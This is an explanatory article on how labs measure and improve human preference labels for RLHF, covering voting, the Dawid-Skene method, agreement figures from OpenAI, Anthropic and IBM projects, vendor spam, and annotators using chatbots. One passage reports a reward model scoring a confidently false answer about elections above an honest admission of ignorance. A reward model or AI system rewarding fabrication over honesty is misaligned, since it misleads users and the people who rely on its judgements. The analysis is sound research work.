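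They also watched for drift, a gradual change in standards that can happen as annotators gain experience or new ones join. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by people. If annotators had begun to prefer one source more often, the reason would probably have been a change in their standards, since the summaries had not changed. The preference stayed roughly constant. This check would not reveal a misunderstanding that annotators had from the start and never lost.

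### Majority votes

If several people label the same item, the lab can use the most common answer. Suppose three annotators each match the researcher on 72% of two-way comparisons, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

Voting should therefore raise agreement with the researcher from 72% to 81%. When Stiennon and colleagues tried it on comparisons that enough people had labelled, agreement rose to 77%, just over half the expected gain. Part of the shortfall could be chance, since they give no margin of error for the 77%, but there are two other possible explanations.

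One possible explanation is that many comparisons had no clear answer. Suppose that on 40% of them the summaries were so close that each annotator matched the researcher only half the time, while on the rest each matched 87% of the time. Individual agreement would be 72%, as observed. Voting would raise agreement to 95% on the clear comparisons and leave it at 50% on the close ones, or 77% overall.

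The other explanation is that annotators made the same mistakes. If they all disagreed with the researcher on the same 21% of comparisons, and each matched 91% of the time on the rest, the figures would again be 72% before voting and 77% after. Better guidelines would help with shared mistakes but could do little about summaries that are equally good. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could ask annotators for their reasons, or judge the same comparisons again some weeks later, since they would often change their own minds when two summaries are close in quality.

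Three votes also cost three times as much as one. OpenAI usually collected a single label for each comparison so it could cover more of them. With enough data, a reward model can average out random mistakes across similar comparisons, as voting does within a single comparison, but neither method removes a mistake that everyone makes.

### Dawid and Skene's method

A simple vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each person is without knowing any of the correct answers. They developed it for medical records, where several clinicians may record different things about the same patient. It also works for annotators who mark a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe.

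The method describes each annotator by a table of probabilities, usually called a confusion matrix. The table gives the probability that the annotator will mark a safe answer as safe or as unsafe, and the same for an unsafe answer. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure, because an annotator may be too strict or too lenient. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example by counting votes. If two of three annotators marked an answer as unsafe, treat it as unsafe with probability 2/3.
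2. Use these guesses to fill in each annotator's table. If an annotator marked as unsafe 90 of the 100 answers that are probably unsafe, the estimated chance of catching an unsafe answer is 90%. Also estimate how common each true label is.
3. Use the tables to work out new probabilities for the true labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

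For three annotators, the formula in the third step is

probability that the true label is k ∝ p(k) × e₁(k) × e₂(k) × e₃(k)

Here p(k) is the estimated share of items whose true label is k. Each e(k) is the probability, from one annotator's table, that the annotator would give the label they gave if the true label were k. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for safe and unsafe still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

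Suppose safe and unsafe answers are equally common, and three annotators make mistakes independently. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana marks an answer as unsafe, and the other two mark it as safe. The probability that an answer is unsafe and gets these labels is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072. The probability that it is safe and gets them is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The answer is therefore unsafe with probability 0.072 / 0.090, or 80%, even though most of the annotators marked it as safe.

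The tables also make it possible to use labels from people with predictable faults. Suppose a strict annotator catches 95% of unsafe answers but also marks 30% of safe ones as unsafe. A "safe" label from this person is strong evidence, because they are 14 times as likely to give it to a safe answer as to an unsafe one. Even someone who always chose the wrong label would be useful, since the method could reverse their answers. Random answers contain no information and get almost no weight.

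This calculation assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. If Ben and Carl misread the guidelines in the same way and always agree, a calculation that starts from the majority vote will always take their label as the true one. The second step then gives them perfect scores and counts each of Ana's disagreements as her error, and further rounds don't change the result. Gold items, whose true labels are fixed in advance, can help if some of them cover the rule that Ben and Carl misread.

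The method also needs many items to be labeled by more than one annotator, and most of OpenAI's 2020 comparisons had only one label. It assumes that every item has a true label. When annotators disagree because an item is ambiguous, the calculation can still give one answer a probability close to 1, and the output won't show that they disagreed.

### When the majority is wrong

Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a hard comparison between two summaries. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will break down in front of her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble choosing her bridal party. One summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, while the other mentions only that she will cry and offend her mother-in-law.

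Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second. The researchers considered the first inaccurate, because she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. They considered the second entirely accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post. The guidelines generally put essence above accuracy, but stated that there were no hard rules for trading them off. Scoring annotators by agreement would count this item against the three who chose the accurate summary. After enough such items, they might learn to guess what others will choose.

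Ziegler and colleagues suggested making the task less ambiguous by having annotators describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, instead of choosing the best of four summaries. Two annotators might disagree about which problem is worst, but each would probably accept that the other had found a real one. Writing an answer takes longer than clicking on a choice, but a reviewer can check it without sharing the annotator's priorities.

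Voting makes labels worse when most annotators lack the knowledge to judge. Suppose three people without medical training each have a 30% chance, independently, of noticing that a fluent answer recommends the wrong treatment. At least two of them will notice only 22% of the time, so a majority vote does worse than asking one of them. If one of the three were instead a doctor who noticed the error, the other two would still outvote the doctor about half the time.

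Google made this situation more likely in late 2024, when it told raters at GlobalLogic that they could no longer skip prompts because they lacked the expertise. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they could skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful, and they had to add a note if the subject was outside their field.

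Google told Engadget that its raters do a wide range of tasks across many products and that their feedback is valuable. This is a reasonable defence of some ratings, since someone who knows no medicine can still judge whether an answer is well organised. The notes in which raters admit they didn't understand an answer could also help if Google used them to send medical claims to a doctor. If it only averaged the ratings, those raters' opinions would count as much as any others.

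### Labels that entered training too early

In OpenAI's "online" experiments of 2019, annotators judged text from a model that was still training, which left little time to check their work. The software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for annotators, and training paused whenever too few answers had come back. Scale had to work hard to make its quality checks fast enough, and quality was still difficult to maintain over a long training run.

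A vendor cannot recognise a bad annotator from one or two answers. If one item in ten is a gold item and the vendor waits for 30 gold answers before deciding, the annotator will have returned 270 real labels by then. When the lab collects labels in a batch, the vendor can delete all 270 before delivering them. In the online experiments, some could already have reached the reward model.

OpenAI retrained the reward model 19 times per run, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. A bad label therefore influenced every later version unless somebody removed it. Removing it would have kept it from affecting the next reward model, but the language model would already have been trained partly on the wrong scores.

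For the 2020 project, the researchers switched to collecting labels in batches, as they had planned. They also took over much of the quality control from the vendors, so it is impossible to say how much of the later improvement came from the slower pace.

### Spam in Scale's work for Google

Scale's Bulba Experts programme for Google was meant to employ experts in relevant fields. According to Futurism, internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. show that between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors instead flooded the programme with what Scale called spam. Scale used the term for gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by GPT models.

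A reviewer with no special knowledge can remove gibberish, but incorrect information is harder to catch. The programme presumably hired experts because ordinary annotators could not judge the material. AI-generated text may be both fluent and correct, so a reviewer may accept it even though the customer paid for an expert's own reasoning.

In a statement that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) reproduces, Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies. According to Scale, the documents showed that the company had "clear safeguards" to find and remove spam before anything reached customers.

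The documents and the reply are compatible. A vendor that catches a lot of spam will have records full of it, and those records would not show how much it missed. Measuring that would require examining the data that Google received. Inc. also raised the possibility that some contributors lacked the credentials the programme required. A spam filter would not reliably catch their mistakes, because an unqualified person can write a sincere and plausible answer that is wrong.

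### Annotators who use AI

In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the summaries' style and keystroke records that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The experiment was small and gave general crowdworkers a task that a chatbot could do in seconds, so it is weak evidence of how many specialists use AI on a lab's projects today.

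More recent evidence from those projects is limited to individual cases. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One saw people using AI "all the time" and said vendors often dismissed them for it. Another admitted using it and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of the work. An internal document indicates that the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, so even if only 1% used AI, that would be more than a hundred people.

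The true rate can't be calculated from dismissals, which leave out anyone reviewers didn't catch and may include people who did nothing wrong. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation habits such as frequent dashes, and work finished very quickly. One contractor told Cox that reviewers often post examples in Slack and ask whether they are AI-generated. The guidelines forbid AI detection software as unreliable and instruct reviewers to judge the overall pattern.

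Reviewers who judge by style can end up suspecting honest annotators. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are AI-written, and reviewers flag 80% of those but also 5% of the human ones. They will flag 80 AI-written answers and 95 human ones, so more than half of the flagged answers will be human-written. Reviewers can do better by looking at several pieces of work from the same person, as the guidelines suggest, but someone who naturally writes like a chatbot will look suspicious every time.

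The same document tells reviewers not to explain to annotators why they suspect them of using AI, because that would help cheats hide it. This makes sense, but it leaves an innocent annotator unable to answer the accusation. A vendor could let the annotator explain the reasoning behind a few recent answers to someone who knows the subject. People who did the work themselves should find that fairly easy, and the vendor would not have to reveal which signs it looks for.

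Mercor told Cox that it hires experts for their judgement, strictly forbids them by contract to complete projects with language models, and invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said it immediately removes an expert from a project after confirming that they used AI for a task. Mercor's reply did not address why annotators do this. The contractor with the termination letter had wanted "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work, while the retail expert had turned to chatbots to meet a shrinking time target.

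AI-written labels can match human ones on some comparisons, and an annotator who consults a model may even do better on gold items. But a lab could get a model's opinion directly for a fraction of the price. The problem is worse when the lab is paying for rubrics on prompts its own model fails, because an annotator who lets a similar model write the rubric is likely to pass on the same misunderstanding. The lab may then mistake agreement between its model and the rubric for progress.

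Preference comparisons are especially hard to check because annotators submit only a choice, with no writing to examine. A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately chose the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. Other raters can outvote a bad choice if several people label each item, but not if only one person sees the comparison.

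Gold items would soon expose anyone who always chose the worst answer, but occasional sabotage is harder to detect. Suppose an annotator who would normally match the researchers on 77% of comparisons deliberately chose the answer they thought was worse on one in ten. Their match rate would fall to 72%, which is also the rate for individual annotators in OpenAI's voting test, who as far as anyone knows were doing their best.

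## Agreement between researchers and annotators in four early projects

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of four projects in which annotators judged text from language models. In three of them, the researchers did some of the same comparisons and reported how often the annotators' choices matched their own. For the fourth, InstructGPT, OpenAI reported only how often annotators agreed with each other. At OpenAI, agreement with researchers rose sharply between 2019 and 2020, when the researchers began talking to annotators directly. OpenAI changed several other things at the same time, so the direct contact may not be what improved the labels.

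### OpenAI's first two projects

In the 2019 project, annotators chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book, or the best of four summaries. Scale recruited the annotators and trained them using the researchers' written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The short instructions defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, but gave no advice on choosing between an accurate summary and a more complete one.

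Ziegler and colleagues measured label quality afterwards. They sampled 100 questions that five annotators had each answered, and two of the paper's authors also answered them. The two authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

The paper gives two sets of figures for how often researchers and annotators agreed. The main text gives 38% for positive continuations and 46% for summaries. An appendix gives 44% and 38%, and lists 38% and 46% as the rates at which annotators agreed with each other. The main text probably uses numbers from the wrong row. In both versions, annotators agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

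For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues made two changes to improve the labels. They collected labels in large batches and kept up what they call a "hands-on relationship" with annotators. They first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few people to do the same and discussed where they disagreed before drafting instructions for a larger group.

The annotators came from Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, and also paid for their training. They could ask the researchers questions and discuss difficult comparisons with each other in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and occasionally had video calls with individual annotators to go over disagreements. The labelling website, which OpenAI built itself, let annotators explain a choice or object to a question.

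These explanations helped researchers understand a surprising choice. In both projects, annotators preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary that came with it. In 2019 the researchers took this as a sign that annotators were not judging quality in the way they had intended. In 2020 they went through 143 such judgements and found 20 in which the opening sentences had scored at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. The annotators' explanations for these 20 made sense. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information not in the article. Some of the choices that looked like poor labelling in 2019 may therefore have been reasonable.

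Annotators in the 2020 project matched the researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, while the researchers matched each other on 73%. The 4-point gap could easily be chance, since the standard errors are 2 and 4 points. Both figures come only from comparisons between two summaries by the same small model, because the researchers had labelled more of those than of any other kind. Across all the data used to train the reward model, the researchers estimated that annotators matched them 73% of the time.

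The researchers agreed with each other much more often when they discussed the comparisons. Working separately, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion could evidently resolve most of their disagreements, which suggests that these were not fixed differences of taste. One researcher may have overlooked a detail in the post, or the two may have settled how much an omission mattered.

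The 95% is weaker evidence about annotators because it covers only comparisons that the researchers had already discussed. People who have just discussed a comparison may agree because one persuaded the other, and may disagree again on the next one. OpenAI could not have discussed every comparison. It released 64,832 from the project, and discussing each one for five minutes would have taken two people more than 5,400 hours apiece. Discussion is worthwhile on that scale only if annotators apply what they learn to comparisons nobody has discussed.

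### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

InstructGPT's annotators had a much broader task, ranking answers to requests from OpenAI's customers that ranged from brainstorming to questions about a document. Ouyang and colleagues chose about 40 contractors, partly for how well they agreed with the researchers. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive language.

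The researchers kept the team small because it is easier to communicate closely with a few contractors who work full time. They answered questions in a chat room and amended the instructions when they were confusing. All nineteen annotators who replied to a satisfaction survey agreed that the instructions had made clear what to do, and they said they appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them. The survey was voluntary, so it may have missed annotators who were less happy.

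The screened annotators agreed with each other less often than the unscreened group did (72.6% against 77.3%). The margins of error are only about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The unscreened group may have had easier comparisons. The screening may also have lowered agreement, because OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive language aimed at many different groups, and people chosen for that may have more varied opinions.

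Neither figure measures how well annotators followed the researchers' wishes. Ouyang and colleagues compare both with the 73% agreement among researchers in the 2020 project, but that figure comes from different people judging summaries. The hiring threshold suggests the InstructGPT annotators started out agreeing with the researchers about three-quarters of the time, but it doesn't show whether months of contact raised that rate.

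Anthropic took a different approach in the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes annotators who held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the annotator chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied opinions would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

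About 30 regular annotators did the high-priority work. Roughly half came from Upwork, where Anthropic could pay by the hour, and half from Mechanical Turk, where it paid per task. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Anthropic selected people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not for agreement with its researchers, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges.

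The researchers invited the regular group of annotators to a Slack channel to check that the pay was fair and hear about problems, and they raised the pay when annotators reported that some models responded slowly. They also used the channel every day to announce tasks, give guidance and discuss difficult cases. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers had compared each annotator's choices with their own and shown the annotator where they differed, but the researchers on this project did not do this.

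One reason was that every annotator wrote a different conversation, so the researchers could not easily give everyone the same gold items. They tried having annotators review each other's conversations, but annotators who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because it was harder to say which reply was better.

When Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Even a representative sample of 320 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

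### The figures corrected for chance

The 2019 annotators chose among four options, while annotators in the later projects chose between two, so the 2019 raw percentages look too low by comparison. The table corrects for this, assuming that people who guess choose each option equally often.

| Project | Who was compared | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, positive continuations | Researcher and annotator | 4 | 38% (main text) or 44% (appendix) | 0.17 or 0.25 |
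| OpenAI 2019, summaries | Researcher and annotator | 4 | 46% (main text) or 38% (appendix) | 0.28 or 0.17 |
| OpenAI 2019, both tasks | Two researchers | 4 | About 60% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI 2020 | Researcher and annotator | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| OpenAI 2020 | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| OpenAI 2020, after discussion | Two researchers | 2 | About 95% | 0.90 |
| InstructGPT, screened | Two annotators | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
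| InstructGPT, unscreened | Two annotators | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic 2022 | Researcher and annotator | 2 | About 63% | 0.26 |

After the correction, Anthropic's 63% is no better than the higher of the 2019 figures. The rise at OpenAI between 2019 and 2020 remains large, and it persists if the 77% is replaced by the 73% for all the training data, which corrects to 0.46.

The researchers' agreement with each other gives an idea of how well an annotator could have done. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that each researcher finds it independently with probability p. On two-way comparisons, two researchers then agree with probability

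p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.73 when p is 0.84. An annotator who always found the right answer would therefore agree with a researcher only 84% of the time, because the researcher would be wrong the other 16%. The 77% agreement in the 2020 project was not far below 84%.

If mistakes in a four-way choice are spread evenly across the wrong answers, two researchers who are both wrong pick the same answer a third of the time. Agreement of 60% then implies that each is right about 76% of the time. The 2019 annotators, who matched the researchers on 38–46% of questions, were far below what was possible. The same calculation for Anthropic's project would require knowing how often its researchers agreed with each other. If they often disagreed about which reply was more helpful, the annotators' 63% agreement with them may have been fairly good.

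### What else changed between 2019 and 2020

OpenAI's improvement probably came from a change in the annotators or the way they worked, rather than from an easier second task. Corrected for chance, the researchers' agreement with one another was about 0.47 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, so they seem to have found the two tasks about equally hard. The correction is only a rough way to compare a choice among four options with a choice between two, but it would have to be badly wrong to account for the rise in annotators' agreement from below 0.3 to about 0.5.

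Higher agreement could come from contact with researchers or from selecting better annotators. Suppose applicants' rates of agreement with the researchers were spread evenly between 55% and 85%. If the researchers hired only the better half, the average would rise from 70% to 77.5% even if no one improved. OpenAI used an entry test in 2020 and dismissed its weakest annotators as the project went on. Scale had also removed poor annotators in 2019, but it judged them against labels from its own trusted workers, who may have misunderstood what the researchers wanted.

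Collecting labels in batches also gave OpenAI more time to find mistakes than Scale had in 2019. Hourly pay may have helped too. Annotators also had to write down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the post, which may have helped by slowing them down.

The contact between researchers and annotators also had several parts. A vendor could deliver the training feedback through software, without anyone being available to talk. The chat room, office hours and video calls did require the researchers' time, but the published figures cover only the whole procedure, so readers cannot separate the effect of these channels from that of the training.

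Agreement can also rise because researchers change their minds, rather than because they correct annotators. OpenAI's researchers talked to the first few annotators before writing the instructions, and could have learned which of their own preferences were hard to defend. The instructions would then have described a standard that both groups found natural.

Annotators on Anthropic's project heard from researchers every day, but agreement was still low, which suggests that contact alone is not enough. The most likely reason is that the researchers were not trying to bring the annotators' judgement into line with their own. However, the task was also more open-ended than summarising a Reddit post, and most of the labels came from people paid per task. Either difference could have lowered agreement, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between OpenAI's projects.

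None of the four projects tested what contact with researchers contributed. To do so, a lab would have to recruit, train and pay all its annotators in the same way, give a randomly chosen half access to the researchers, and then measure both halves on new comparisons.

### Better models from labels that disagreed

Anthropic's models improved despite annotators' low agreement with researchers. Annotators clearly preferred the later versions, and they chose the final model's replies over those of professional writers about 57% of the time. These preferences are weak evidence of improvement by themselves, because the same group had supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that it is "perilous" to judge a model by the preferences of the people who trained it.

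Anthropic also had a more independent test, a set of paired answers its researchers had built earlier to measure whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The reward model, trained on the annotators' choices, picked the answer the researchers considered better 86% of the time. People averaged 75% on the same test, according to Google researchers cited by Bai and colleagues.

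Annotators who matched the researchers on 63% of comparisons trained a reward model that scored 86% by the researchers' own standard. The model was tested on a different set of comparisons, and its score may be higher partly because those pairs were clearer. A reward model can also average out random mistakes over tens of thousands of labels. Consistent with this, Anthropic's largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the annotators did on the same 320 comparisons.

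The reward model's worst failures on the test all involved honesty. In one example, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In the first answer, the assistant admits it doesn't know. In the second, it confidently gives an explanation with false details, such as that a candidate needs at least 250 electors to win (the real number is 270). The reward model scored the second answer much higher. Anthropic had warned the annotators in their instructions about invented facts and web addresses but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often chose replies with broken links.

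OpenAI's 2020 project is further evidence that agreement with researchers is an imperfect guide to a label's value. Stiennon and colleagues tried filtering out low-confidence labels or the annotators who agreed less with researchers, but this did not improve the reward model and generally made it less accurate.

A weak label still contains some information. If a two-way label is right with probability p, and both answers are equally likely to be better, it carries

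1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 0.39 bits for an annotator who is right 85% of the time and 0.07 bits for one who is right 65% of the time. The weaker annotator's labels are worth about a sixth as much, but throwing them away still loses something, as long as the mistakes are random.

The result might not hold for a worse group of annotators. OpenAI had already screened its annotators and dismissed the weakest, so few very bad labels may have been left to remove. It also tested the reward models against labels from the same group. If some of these annotators shared a bias, a reward model that learned it would have scored better.

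Removing annotators can make a big difference when their mistakes lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of this kind and found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, but a lab that relied on OpenAI's experience with summaries and kept every label could end up with a noticeably different idea of what is harmful.

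### Figures published since

A later paper, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), compares how two groups judged 209 pairs of answers from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model. One group was made up of highly educated internal annotators who had been through several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public. Each group could prefer either answer or call them equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other called them equal.

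If both groups had guessed at random, choosing each of the three options equally often, they would have agreed on a third of the pairs and given opposite verdicts on 22%. Corrected for chance agreement, the 70% becomes 0.55, close to the 0.54 from OpenAI's 2020 project. However, the internal annotators were not the researchers, and they could avoid a difficult choice by calling the answers equal. OpenAI had left out comparisons on which either person had no preference.

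Other figures measure only how well annotators agree with each other. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two public datasets of more than 10,000 preference comparisons each and reported chance-corrected agreement of 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. The formula penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so opposite verdicts lower the score much more than a difference between "slightly better" and "much better". These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above. Like InstructGPT's 72.6%, they do not show whether annotators were doing what the researchers wanted.

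*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, points out that companies keep their annotation work private, so nobody outside can check whether a model behaves as its annotators' instructions specified. Published preference data is of limited use for this. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and the label. An outsider who relabelled the comparisons could measure agreement with the original annotators, but could not tell which annotators had been able to ask a researcher for help.

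## Direct and relayed feedback compared

Researchers at IBM came closer to isolating the effect of contact, because they gave the same job to two groups of annotators over the same year. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* describes seven internal annotators employed by IBM and forty external ones hired through a vendor. The internal annotators and the researchers could question and correct each other directly. The vendor's representative relayed every instruction, question and correction between the researchers and the external annotators.

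### The task and the two groups

Both groups wrote conversations to test chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Such a chatbot searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and bases its answer on them. In each turn, the annotator asked a question, checked the passages the chatbot had found, searched for better ones and corrected the answer until the passages supported it. A vague question such as "What time does the bank open?" could be useful because a good chatbot should ask which branch the user means.

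A question that the chatbot answers perfectly makes a poor test, so the researchers judged a conversation partly by how many answers the annotator had edited and how many different passages it drew on. Neither measure is perfect. For example, an annotator could raise the first by rewording answers that were already correct.

Internal annotators could get a quick, personal reply by email, Slack or video call. The researchers met the external annotators' vendor representative every week and answered questions in batches, and the representative decided how to pass the answers on. The researchers never heard what the external annotators thought of the tutorials.

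### Results before and after feedback

In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers advised both groups to ask questions that needed new passages and that the chatbot would not get right the first time. They improved the training slides, added examples, and built hints and a final checklist into the annotation tool. The internal annotators also had video meetings and a second small pilot, during which the researchers commented on their work.

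After this, edited answers per conversation rose from 1.5 to 7.0 in the internal group and from 1.1 to 3.0 in the external group. The internal annotators had also doubled the length of their conversations, which gave them more answers to edit, so edited answers per turn are a fairer measure of the advantage of direct contact.

| | Internal, pilot | Internal, main task | External, pilot | External, main task |
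|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 53 | 127 | 33 | 491 |
| Turns per conversation | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Edited answers per conversation | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Edited answers per turn | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Different passages per conversation | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Different passages per turn | 1.08 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.74 |

The internal group's lead in edits is smaller when measured per turn, at 0.92 edits against the external group's 0.71. The internal group was also slightly ahead before the feedback. Its rate then rose by a little over 0.5, and the external group's rose by a little over 0.4, so relayed advice and a better tool seem to have achieved most of what direct contact did.

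This calculation may make the relayed loop look better than it was, because edits per turn cannot exceed 1 and the internal annotators had almost reached that limit. They left 8% of answers unedited, compared with 29% in the external group. The number of passages has no such limit, and on that measure the internal group started slightly behind but improved nearly twice as much per turn.

The vendor's quality team had also removed the worst external work, rejecting 309 of 800 conversations, so the table covers only the remaining 491. The internal group's work did not go through a similar filter.

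Internal annotators then reviewed conversations from both groups, along with some that a language model had written. They could correct answers and change which passages counted as relevant, but could not change the questions or add passages. They accepted 110 of 127 internal conversations (87%) and 173 of 251 external ones (69%). If those 251 were typical of the 491, only about 42% of the original 800 external conversations would have passed both checks.

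The researchers reported that 72% of the model's conversations were accepted, although their table gives 53 of 75, or 71%. This was about as high as the rate for external annotators whose work the vendor had already filtered. But a conversation did not have to be very demanding to be accepted. An automatic check flagged any conversation of *n* questions that used fewer than 2(*n* − 1) different passages. The model's conversations averaged 5.9 turns, so they needed about 10 passages on average to avoid being flagged, but they averaged only 4.6.

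### What else differed between the groups

IBM paid internal annotators by the hour and external annotators for each accepted conversation. Unless that payment rose with length, external annotators had no financial reason to write more than the minimum number of turns. This could explain why external conversations stayed at about four turns after the feedback while internal ones doubled in length.

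Pay may also explain a difference that the researchers attribute to the feedback loop. They report that internal annotators spent 60–75 minutes on a conversation and external ones 30–45, and suggest that distance from the researchers made the external group faster and less careful. However, the external annotators wrote shorter conversations and don't seem to have rushed each turn. Dividing the times by the average number of turns gives about 8–10 minutes per turn for internal annotators and 7–11 for external ones.

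The internal annotators were also more experienced. Five of the seven had worked in annotation for at least five years, while 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had less than three years' experience. During the project, the internal group wrote about 1,500 conversations, or 214 each, and the external group wrote about 5,000, or 125 each. The internal annotators also reviewed other people's conversations, so they could learn what got a conversation rejected.

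The reviewers may have preferred their own group's work. To check for this, the researchers looked at the external conversations and found that 74% of the rejected ones and 60% of the accepted ones had at least one automatic warning. From these figures, reviewers rejected about 36% of the conversations with a warning and 23% of those without. This suggests the reviewers had good reasons for some rejections, but the warnings explain only part of their decisions. Hiding the author's group from the reviewers would have been a better test.

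The survey contains some of the best evidence for direct contact. Annotators were supposed to settle which passages were relevant before editing the answer, since otherwise they might correct it against the wrong evidence. All seven internal annotators described the steps in the right order, but three of the ten external annotators who said they had written more than 100 conversations did not. A researcher watching one of them work could have corrected the mistake in minutes, but it persisted through more than 100 conversations and the weekly meetings with the vendor. However, these three may have worked correctly and answered the survey carelessly.

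The researchers acknowledge that this was not a controlled study and that pay could have affected quality. Their results are consistent with a benefit from direct contact, but a vendor might have got much of the same improvement by hiring experienced people and paying them by the hour, while still relaying feedback between them and the researchers.

### IBM's remedy

IBM's researchers could not talk to the external annotators, so they divided the work between the internal and external groups. They first used the internal group's comments to improve the guidelines for both groups, since the internal group had already raised many of the faults in the external group's early conversations. The external annotators then wrote conversations, and the internal annotators reviewed and repaired them.

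The researchers also recommend giving external annotators narrower tasks, such as writing an opening question that forces the chatbot to ask for clarification. Someone who knows the project better can then write the rest of the conversation.

This arrangement saves internal annotators much less time per turn than per conversation. They took 30–45 minutes to review a conversation and accepted 69%, so at the midpoint of that range, each usable external conversation takes about 54 minutes of internal time. An internal conversation that a colleague also reviews takes about 121 minutes. The same staff could therefore deliver more than twice as many conversations by reviewing external work, but only about 23% more turns, because the external conversations are much shorter. The actual saving is probably somewhat larger, since reviewers could stop reading once they had decided to reject a conversation.

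Hints in the tool were meant to replace some of the advice a researcher would give in person. They appeared while the annotator was working, for example when a conversation kept returning to the same passages. Asked how much quality would suffer without the hints, on a scale from 1 to 5, internal annotators gave an average of 4.29. External annotators, who most needed a substitute for the researchers, gave an average of 2.88. The internal annotators had talked to the people who wrote the hints, so they may have understood better why the hints mattered.

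### Written feedback in a controlled experiment

An experiment that assigns people to different kinds of feedback avoids many of these problems. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (*Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, 2012) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to review six products they owned. One group got no feedback. Another checked its own reviews against a list of criteria, such as whether the review compared the product with others. In a third group, a researcher assessed each review against the same list and sent the worker the results, with comments, while the worker was writing the next one.

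The researcher rated every original review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from. The average was 5.69 with no feedback, 6.01 with the researcher's feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. Compared with no feedback, the average was higher by about a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation (a measure of their spread) with the researcher's feedback, and by about half with self-assessment. The difference between the researcher's feedback and self-assessment was small enough to be due to chance.

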